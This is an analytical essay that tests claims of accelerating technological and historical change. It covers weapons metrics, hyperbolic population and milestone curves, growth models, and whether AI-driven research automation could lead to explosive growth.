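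The data also can't show which type of growth occurred. Kott and colleagues tried five curves, which explained between 94.2% and 96.1% of the variation. Plain exponential growth fit worst, and they rejected it because it gave rate of fire almost no weight. Two exponentials with a sudden change in 1832 fit best, slightly better than their smooth curve.

#### Clocks, engines and rockets

Kott and colleagues took the year 1832 from *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979), by the engineer Lienhard. Lienhard studied 14 mostly civilian technologies and calculated how many times better each became in 30 years, roughly an inventor's working life. The table shows eight of them.

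| Technology | Measure | Period | Improvement in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 times |
| Steam engine | Efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 times |
| Land vehicle | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 times |
| Refrigeration | Coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5 times |
| Electric light | Light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 times |
| Aircraft | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10 times |
| Liquid-fuelled rocket | Height | 1926–57 | 807 times |
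| Computer | Speed | 1945–70 | A trillion times |

Technologies that began before the 1830s roughly doubled in quality every 30 years. Among those that began later, newer technologies tended to improve faster. Lienhard also found that each technology kept its original pace. Land vehicles did not start improving faster when aircraft appeared. By his account, the acceleration came entirely from new technologies, which he thought set the pace for each other.

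The flat part of Lienhard's trend is based on only four technologies. The steep part comes from short records of young technologies that became famous because they improved so fast, and the figure of a trillion for the computer extrapolates 25 years of data to 30.

His forecasts have been inaccurate. Extending the trend, he calculated that devices invented in 1979 should improve five-million-fold every decade, but no well-known technology of that period has come close. In his data, the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and his trend implied that this would continue. The pace soon slowed to a doubling every two years, or about 32-fold in a decade.

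### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent. If each new weapon doubles capability, new weapons appear at even intervals under exponential growth, so Turchin and colleagues' steady count of new weapons and Kott's 60-year doublings before the 1830s could describe the same history.

Progress can also appear to accelerate in one unit but not in another. Lienhard measured coldness by the inverse of absolute temperature, which rises without limit as temperature approaches absolute zero. The record low fell from 233 degrees above absolute zero in 1860 to 82 in 1877 and about 0.3 in 1933. Progress accelerated in inverse units, but in degrees most of the fall had happened by 1877. Physicists have good reasons to prefer the inverse, but there is no theory for deciding whether doubling a weapon's range is worth more than doubling its rate of fire.

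| Measure | What it scores | Shape of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin and colleagues | 46 technologies, present or absent | Nearly straight line, ending at the Industrial Revolution |
| Dupuy | People a weapon could disable in an hour, if packed together | Nearly flat for hand weapons until the 1800s, then explosive |
| Morris | Judged capacity, relative to the West in 2000 | Near zero until the 1800s, then explosive |
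| Kott | Mainly energy per unit of time and mass | Exponential, four times faster after the 1830s |
| Kott and colleagues | Fitted mix of four features of infantry weapons | Smooth acceleration since 1200 |
| Lienhard | Best physical measure for each technology | Constant pace, then faster for each new technology |

Every measure that spans the nineteenth century rises faster after it than before. Kott and colleagues took the 1830s date from Lienhard, so the agreement on that date is weaker evidence than it looks, but Dupuy's and Morris's scores also show the acceleration.

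The measures differ on what happened next. The doubling time for Kott's direct-fire weapons stayed the same for 180 years. Lienhard expected each new technology to improve faster than the last, but the chip has already broken that rule. The case for one large increase in pace during the nineteenth century is therefore much stronger than the case for continued acceleration since then.

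## Curves fitted to milestones and population

If history has been speeding up along a smooth curve, its formula might be used to predict when the next transformation is due. People have tried this for more than a century. Their predicted dates include 1921, 2004 and 13 November 2026, all of which have passed.

### Henry Adams and the square root of 300

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest attempts in *A Law of Acceleration*, written in 1904. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. As a check, he started with the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean liner in 1905 and halved it for each decade going back. This gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

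Adams had no such statistics for the years before 1820. He assumed that power had doubled every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century, and carried the same rate back to 1400 "to save trouble". A steady ten-year doubling is only exponential growth, so the acceleration in his law comes from the change between the slow early rate, which he had guessed, and the fast later one.

Henry Adams expected Americans in the year 2000 to control "unlimited power". Ten more doublings after 1900 would have multiplied the world's power by 1,024, but energy use grew roughly ten- to twentyfold in the twentieth century.

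In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Henry Adams divided the history of thought into phases and proposed that each lasts, in years, the square root of the one before. He estimated that the religious phase lasted 90,000 years and the mechanical phase 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about 17.5 years would then end in 1917, and an "ethereal" phase of about four years would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the last phase would end in about 2025.

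The rule has a basic flaw, because its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years. In months, the same period is 3,600, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. In centuries, it is three, whose square root is 1.73 centuries, or 173 years. The electric phase would therefore end in 1905 if calculated in months and in 2073 if calculated in centuries. Adams admitted that he was only guessing at what a trained physicist would do.

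### Von Foerster's doomsday

The next famous date was based on real data. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

A population *N* with a growth rate *a* changes by *aN* a year. Biologists often assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, since crowded animals compete for food, and this produces an S-curve that levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for people, who can communicate and cooperate against nature. Their growth rate rises with population:

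*a* = *a*₀ *N*^(1/*k*).

Solving the equation gives a population that becomes infinite at a finite date, *t*₀:

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*.

They let the data set all three constants, and the result was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The curve's typical error against the 24 population estimates was about 7%. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is nearly the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, with population equal to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the predicted date. That date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

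The next table compares the formula with what happened. The last column is the growth rate the formula requires, 0.99 divided by the years left.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth required (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26 |

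The formula looked good for thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern says that it beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s and that the real population fell behind it only from about 1993, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). But the formula's early figures were below the real population, so growth could slow for decades before the population fell behind. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, a few years after the article came out, and is now below 1%.

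The main reason is that people had fewer children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that halving it would hold the population steady, and they wanted a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat". The rate fell without any such worldwide mechanism. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer and far fewer children die.

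The population could not have followed the curve much past 2010 anyway, because the formula's growth rate passes 6% a year at about that time. The countries with the highest birth rates have had only about 50 to 60 births a year per 1,000 people, so growth could not go much above 6% even if nobody died.

The world's population was about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026, according to GeekWeek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026). The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

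#### A curve for three centuries

Von Foerster and colleagues also said that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their times. If true, this would be impressive, because a formula that keeps giving the same answer as data accumulate is probably describing something real.

Newer data don't support the claim. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found roughly exponential growth until about 3000 BC, then a slow acceleration until about 1700, and hyperbolic growth only from 1700 to 2000. Extrapolating the data before 1700 gives an infinite population in the year 3130, about 1,100 years later than the 2030 date given by the data from 1700 to 2000.

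Even the modern end date is uncertain. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000 and got best-fit exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to 1 to be consistent with a simple hyperbola. Yakovenko chose 2030 because it also suits his formula for the slowdown since 2000.

Under that formula, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of going to infinity, then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. If GeekWeek's figure of 8.3 billion is right, the population has already passed that peak, four years early, and is still rising. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but on those figures the population would still pass the peak, only later.

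Population growth did accelerate, and the evidence for this does not depend on anyone's choice of inventions. Most of the acceleration came in the three centuries after 1700, as did most of the rise in the measures of weapons.

### Milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

Ray Kurzweil's best-known charts cover a much longer period. For his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he based several of them on a list of 28 milestones that Modis had assembled from thirteen sources. Kurzweil left out the first, the Big Bang. The other 27 run from the origin of the Milky Way, which Modis dated to 10 billion years ago, through the first mammals, stone tools, farming and the printing press, to the internet in 1995.

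Kurzweil plotted how long each milestone had to wait for the next. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned these figures upside down. If the next milestone came 100 years later, the rate at that point is one hundredth of a milestone a year. Korotayev, a Russian scholar who builds mathematical models of history, then looked for the formula and end date that fitted best. He found

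rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*),

leaving out an exponent of 1.003 that makes almost no difference. The fit has an R² of 0.999, meaning that the formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate.

According to this formula, milestones were a century apart two hundred years before 2029, a thousand years apart two thousand years before it, and a billion years apart two billion years before it. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that it is hyperbolic.

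According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects AI to match people at everything by 2029 and people to merge with AI in a "Singularity" by 2045. He bases these dates mainly on trends in computing, so the match between his 2029 date and Korotayev's does not confirm either.

Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, had meanwhile compiled a separate list of 20 turning points since the origin of life. Korotayev gave it the same treatment and got almost the same formula:

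rate = 1.886 / (2027 − *t*)^1.01,

with an R² of 0.9991.

### How a list can produce the curve by itself

Suppose that someone draws up a list of great events by working towards the present, and that each event happened half as long ago as the one before. The list might have entries from 16,000, 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. Let *T* be the date from which the list-maker counts back. An event at time *t* then has an age of *T* − *t*, and the next event has half that age. The gap between them is

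(*T* − *t*) − (*T* − *t*)/2 = (*T* − *t*)/2,

and the rate, which is one divided by the gap, is

rate = 2 / (*T* − *t*).

This is Korotayev's formula, with 2 in place of 2.054 and the list-maker's own date in place of 2029. The derivation uses no facts about history. A list-maker could follow the halving rule whether change was speeding up, steady or slowing down, by adjusting what counts as great.

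Modis's list comes close to the halving rule. It goes from 10 billion years ago to 50 years ago in 25 steps, so each milestone is on average 2.15 times as long ago as the next. Halving is a natural way to divide the past, since people think of recent history in decades, earlier history in centuries and prehistory in ages. Panov's list passes from geological eras to Stone Age cultures to the periods of written history, and each of these schemes has finer divisions than the one before. Modis also groups events into time bins that widen further back, which favors the same pattern.

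The high R² is little evidence for the formula, because even a carelessly chosen list would produce one. Suppose each event's age is a random fraction, between a quarter and three-quarters, of the age of the one before. Over 26 gaps, the constant would come out at about 2.1 and R² at about 0.997. R² is high because the rates on the list differ more than a hundred-million-fold, so an error of a third or a half barely lowers it. After the first stone tools, for example, Korotayev's formula puts the next milestone 1.07 million years later, while Modis's list has it 1.65 million years later. Between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, the formula gives 102 million years and the list gives 71 million.

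None of this proves that history did not accelerate. But the same chart would appear whether it had or not.

### Do independent lists settle it?

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about the events and dates in both lists until he saw how closely the results agreed. Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other, and their original lists had no source in common. Modis used works in English, and Panov mostly Russian ones. Population then gave a third series of the same form, with an exponent near 1 and an end date of 2027, and three mistaken series would be unlikely to agree so well.

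#### The shape

Two people who both divide the past by halving will get the same formula even if they never choose the same event. Something close to this happened with the two lists of milestones, which Korotayev finds match only weakly between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. He takes the weak match to show how independent the lists are. But if the history of life had a definite series of turning points, two careful researchers should have found many of the same ones. A shared habit of halving would produce lists that agree on the spacing but not on the events.

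#### The date

The remote past can't help to fix the date, since moving the end of the curve by twenty years makes no visible difference to an event a million years ago. The last few gaps decide it. Rearranging the formula for a single gap gives

*T* = *t* + constant × gap.

| List | Gap | End date from this gap alone |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | 1775–1900 | 2032 |
| Modis | 1900–1950 | 2003 |
| Modis | 1950–1995 | 2042 |
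| Panov | 1835–1950 | 2052 |
| Panov | 1950–1991 | 2027 |

The dates calculated from single gaps differ by up to half a century, and the fitted dates of 2029 and 2027 are compromises between them. Both lists include an event in 1950 and end in the 1990s, and the two men published within a few years of each other, so it is not surprising that the fitted dates are close. If Panov's last event had been the release of ChatGPT in 2022 instead of the Soviet collapse in 1991, the last row would give 2086.

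The end date depends as much on the method as on the list of turning points. Panov calculated 2004 from his own turning points, 23 years earlier than Korotayev's date. In 2001, another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, used a third series and obtained 1981. Korotayev says in a note that he would not take the closeness of the dates too seriously, because it involves "a very high degree of coincidence".

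#### The population curve

Population is the strongest part of the reply because, unlike a list of milestones, it doesn't depend on someone choosing what to count. But the population curve's end date of 2027 depends on modern growth, and data from before 1700 point to a date eleven centuries later. The two formulas also describe different quantities, the number of people alive and how often milestones occur.

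Korotayev connects the milestone and population curves through calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the human population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's turning points and the next, while the time between turning points shrank by about the same factor. Many theorists think that more people produce more inventions, which could explain such a link. However, the match follows automatically if both curves are hyperbolic and end at the same date, because a hyperbolic population grows 2.7 times whenever the time left before that date shrinks by a factor of 2.7, whatever the cause. Fomin's result is therefore the same agreement between the curves in another form.

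The link also can't explain most of the milestone curve. Eleven of Modis's 27 milestones come before the first stone tools, when there were no people.

#### The forecast

Predicting events that were not on the list is a better test of the formula. Korotayev's version, starting from the internet in 1995, puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before the end of 2029. Modis's list counts nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik as a single milestone. By that standard, all the AI of the past fifteen years is probably one milestone too, even though one could name an AI breakthrough for several of the predicted dates.

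Modis (2024) made a similar test in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, extending his own list of milestones on the assumption that the rate grows by a constant factor from each milestone to the next. Each rate was about 2.1 times the last, so the gaps between milestones roughly halved, as in the halving rule. On this assumption, new milestones should have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with the rest crowded into the following months. He judged that none had come.

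### Two authors who expect a slowdown

The two people who know the milestone lists best don't expect the rate of change to become infinite. Korotayev treats the date when the curve reaches infinity as a turning point, after which change will slow down over the long term. He thinks the slowdown already began in about 1973, and cites studies that find slower economic growth and innovation since then. Population also stopped following its hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the predicted date.

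This reading is more sensible than Kurzweil's, but the milestones don't support it. Both lists follow the accelerating curve up to their last gap, which began in 1950 and ended in the 1990s, so they show no turn in 1973. The evidence for a slowdown comes from population and economic data, and Korotayev wrote in 2018, before generative AI was in wide use.

Modis disagrees more sharply with how Kurzweil used his work. In the abstract of *The Singularity Myth* (Modis 2005), he calls it "para-science" that neglects precise definitions and uncertainties. He thinks exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He gives a milestone a higher complexity score the sooner the next one follows, and fits a bell-shaped curve to the scores. The curve peaks at about the present, so later milestones should be further and further apart.

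Modis's forecasts have also changed. His original bell curve put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. He then decided that AI was the milestone he had expected in 2033 and that it had arrived in 2023. His 2025 paper puts the next one between 2050 and 2052.

Fitted curves that peak at the present, or go to infinity just after it, are suspicious because they depend heavily on the last few milestones. Modis reports that the bell curve and the accelerating curve fit his original list about equally well except at the most recent point. That point is the interval from about 1950 to the internet, which would be shorter if he had listed Sputnik or the moon landing as a separate milestone.

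## Whether growth feeds on itself, and what AI would change

A good fit alone isn't enough to choose between Modis's bell curve and an accelerating one. A trend helps predict the future only if its cause still operates. One possible cause of past acceleration, according to economists, is that people have ideas, ideas raise the food supply, and more food supports more people, who have more ideas.

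### People and ideas

The standard version of this theory comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Inventing the plough costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million, because one person's use of an idea leaves it free for everyone else. If each person also has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves faster when there are more people. With *N* for population, *T* for the level of technology and *k* for inventiveness per person,

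d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*.

The other assumption comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus. When people have more food than they need to live on, more of their children survive, until the population is as large as the technology can support:

*N* = *cT*.

Population and technology then always grow at the same percentage rate, which is *kN*, so

d*N*/d*t* = *kN*².

The growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, which is the simplest case of hyperbolic growth. The end date follows from looking at 1/*N*, which falls by exactly *k* every year. A number that falls by a fixed amount each year must reach zero at some date *t*₀, and the formula is then infinite:

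*N* = 1 / (*k*(*t*₀ − *t*)).

This gives von Foerster's curve and explains why it arises. Kremer's own equations also account for crowding on limited land, which changes the constant but not the curve's shape.

Kremer tested the theory on estimates of world population going back a million years. Population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each extra billion people. The table applies that slope to a few dates.

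| Year | Population (billions) | Growth expected (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 4.2 | under 1 |

Kremer chose the slope to fit the data up to 1990, which partly explains the agreement in the middle rows. A separate test uses regions that lost contact around 10,000 BC, when the ice sheets melted and the sea covered the land bridges. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the last inhabitants had died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates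 that all five would fall in order of size by chance only one time in 120.

That calculation assumes that only size mattered. The Old World also had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, which could explain much of its lead. The model also predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500, but his own estimate of the true figure, which is rather low, is 0.36. I think the regional evidence makes it plausible that population mattered, but it can't show that growth was proportional to population.

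### Why the loop broke

Kremer's fuller model predicts that population growth will eventually slow. Population can grow only so fast because women can have only so many children, but the model sets no limit on how fast technology can grow. Once technology outpaces population, income per person starts to rise. Richer parents then have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and they spend more on each child's education. Birth rates had been falling in some rich countries since the nineteenth century, and the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s.

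Scott Alexander writes in *1960* (2019), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, that the time the world economy took to double shrank for thousands of years until around 1960. He thinks it stopped shrinking because people began to turn extra wealth into machines instead of children, and a machine such as a tractor can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything.

Technology did not stop improving, because a growing share of people in rich countries became researchers. Whether that can go on depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer also considers the equation

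d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*^φ,

where φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps with new discoveries. The first equation is the case where φ is 1. From modern and historical growth rates Kremer gets a value of about 0.4, which means that each time technology doubles, the same number of people improve it about a third more slowly. Steady growth then needs a steadily growing number of researchers.

The old loop between population and technology could continue even as ideas got harder to find, because better technology supported so many more people. If land accounts for a third of output, doubling technology supports eight times as many people. Kremer shows that population growth would still have accelerated if each invention had added only a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The loop broke because greater wealth stopped leading to more people, not because ideas got harder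 to find.

### Three eras instead of one curve

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history without continuous acceleration. The 2000 revision models world output as three periods of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the last.

| Era | Time for the world economy to double | When it became the main source of growth |
|---|---|---|
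| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson proposes that a new way of growing starts as a small sector and keeps growing at the same rate until it makes up most of the economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy took about a century to double. His three-era model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, but it has more adjustable numbers.

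He then asked what would happen if history repeated itself. Farming doubled output 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. If the next era speeds things up by the same factors, the economy will double every

6.3 years / 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks, or 6.3 years / 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks.

Hanson thought such a change could come within a century.

This is a lot to infer from two ratios. The foraging figure is especially weak, because Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. The industrial figure is also an extrapolation. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, and Hanson's curve approaches that pace only slowly. According to the curve, the economy should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years by 2020, but its doubling between 2000 and 2019 took 19 years. Another version of his model, with four eras, gives a doubling time for the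 next era of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

### A curve with luck in it

The most careful statistical work on the hyperbolic side is by David Roodman, who described it in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and assumed that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, *y*:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + random shocks.

Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if *B* is above zero, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy makes it grow about 1.5 times as fast.

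The shocks stand for events like the Black Death, and their effects last because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Roodman ran the model thousands of times from the same starting point. In one run output exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it had not exploded by AD 5000. Real history falls near the middle of the range.

Starting from 2019, the formula's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Under the formula, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this figure does not include the chance that the formula is wrong.

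Roodman's own checks suggest the model is wrong in an important way. He repeatedly fitted it to the data up to one date and used it to forecast output at the next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while output at four dates since 1990 was unusually low compared with the forecasts. The smooth curve therefore underestimates the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth. We would expect the second error if the population loop had stopped.

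He doesn't expect infinite output either. New ideas take time to spread, and the economy could run short of natural resources. In one of his simulations, that shortage turns the explosion into a collapse. He takes the result as a sign that the long-run path is unstable, and thinks AI is the most likely route to another burst of growth.

### How much the ancient numbers can bear

The strongest challenge to both Kremer and Roodman is about data. Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted a growth equation like Roodman's to the population figures up to 1700, the exponent came out between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the figures can't rule out plain exponential growth before the Industrial Revolution.

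Garfinkel thinks a single jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as growth that had been accelerating for ten thousand years. He also doubts that invention drove most growth before then. Farmers raised output without inventing anything, by clearing new land and adopting crops from elsewhere.

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose view of the atomic bomb came up earlier, replied at length under the post. He agrees that the numbers between AD 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use. But some acceleration must have happened before the modern period. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the ten thousand years before that, it would have multiplied by

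5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000,

which is far more than anyone believes. Christiano also notes that growth clearly accelerated between 1500 and the twentieth century, where the data are better. Garfinkel answers that this is just what a single drawn-out transition would look like.

In the same discussion, Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in episodes. He pointed out that this does little to rule out another explosion, since Hanson's model consists entirely of episodes and has the most extreme forecast.

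I think Garfinkel is right about the ancient data, which are too poor to establish a law of growth. Yakovenko's refitted population data also support Garfinkel's view, since they show hyperbolic growth only from 1700 to 2000. That leaves a few centuries of good evidence for a feedback loop and a clear reason why it ended. The case that AI could speed up growth therefore has to rest on that loop and on whether machines could restart it.

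### Machines as researchers

Alexander argues that money used to produce more researchers, because it bought food that let people raise more children, but that this stopped working reliably once people began to choose smaller families. If AI can do research, money can buy chips to run more AI researchers, whose discoveries make more money. The AI need not be cleverer than a person, as long as more of it can be made. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* expects slow growth because human fertility is limited, but it makes the same exception for AI.

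Standard economic models allow growth to feed on itself. In Roodman's simplest example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Reinvestment doubles all four. Twice the inputs with twice the technology give four times the output, which leaves four times as much to reinvest. Each stock then triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because technology multiplies what the other inputs produce. If the workforce is fixed, or technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy spends on it, the acceleration can fade.

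But the example assumes each round of technology is as easy to develop as the last. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on making AI cheaper to run, on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the time each later doubling takes depends on how much more research it needs than the one before.

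| Doubling of efficiency | 1.5 times as much research (months) | Twice as much (months) | 3 times as much (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 3rd | 6.8 | 12 | 27 |
| 4th | 5.1 | 12 | 41 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 12 | 61 |
| All five | 37 | 60 | 158 |

In the left-hand column, twice as many researchers face only 1.5 times as much work, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 48 months. In the middle column, the extra researchers exactly keep up with the extra work, so progress is exponential. In the right-hand column, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

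Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so that alone doesn't settle the argument. The answer depends on whether each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same condition in reverse: progress accelerates if doubling the research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. The paper compares efficiency gains to population growth among artificial researchers, which makes this process Kremer's loop with chips in place of farmland.

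In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips went through more than twenty doublings in that time, so the number of researchers needed rose by only about 14% per doubling. If the number of chip designers had doubled with each generation of chips, progress would have accelerated enormously.

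AI software is the more relevant case, but the evidence is thinner. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software. The chess program Stockfish, which has some of the best data, fell slightly on the slow side of the threshold, while others fell on the fast side with wide margins of error. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists measuring this condition as future work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is optimistic and predicts that ideas getting harder to find will slow progress only a little once AI can do research, though it leaves open whether progress will slow before then.

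### Weak links

The example also assumes that AI does all of the research. Many economists think this is the assumption most likely to fail. If a project has ten steps that take a week each, and AI does nine of them instantly, the project takes one week instead of ten. Making the AI a thousand times faster would not shorten the project further, because a person still needs a week to do the tenth step.

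Economists call such steps weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers, which can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) very quickly, though people still decide which matrix to invert. Our computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and computing. Jones still thinks AI could well raise it, once machines have taken over the great majority of the weak links.

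In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) split American production into tasks and estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most gains came from moving tasks from people to machines. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of the later growth in business productivity would not have happened.

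They then run the model forward, with AI helping to find the ideas that automate further tasks. Growth accelerates for at least fifty years, but if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in about 2060. The gap between these results suggests that the past constrains the forecast very little. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the two economists compiled its record of which tasks firms automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT, a step they themselves call heroic.

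Other economists accept the bottlenecks and still find that growth could explode. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, published in April 2026, in which discoveries in one field help research in others. In this model, growth can explode if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The two camps mostly share the same mathematics but disagree about how quickly AI will take over the last steps done by humans.

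#### Experiments

Computing power is an obvious candidate for a weak link in AI research. Researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips. If experiments matter as much as researchers in the example above, doubling the researchers without adding chips raises research output only about 1.4 times. Even in the most favourable column, where the work rises 1.5 times, each doubling then takes about 6% longer than the last, so there is no explosion.

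Much therefore depends on how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the spending and staffing of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, researchers could replace computing power quite easily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, they could hardly replace it at all. Ten years of data from four companies are too little to show which version is right.

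People in the field are also divided. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a limit in eleven conversations, but some of those researchers saw it as an engineering problem that money would solve. Many expected choosing good ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two thought coming up with ideas would be easy and telling good ones from bad would be the bottleneck.

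### Evidence from 2026

AI has sped up research most clearly in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade, so the increase did not come mainly from searching for them.

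This is strong evidence that AI can do original research, and it shows that machines can do more than help with the routine parts. It is weaker evidence for a feedback loop. Mathematics has unusually few weak links, since it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. Proofs also don't bring in money for more chips, so they don't speed up the next round of research the way cheaper AI would.

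The companies that build AI are a better test, but their reports conflict. In October 2026 Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the unusually good score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and more investment in the organisation. This looks very much like the effect of weak links.

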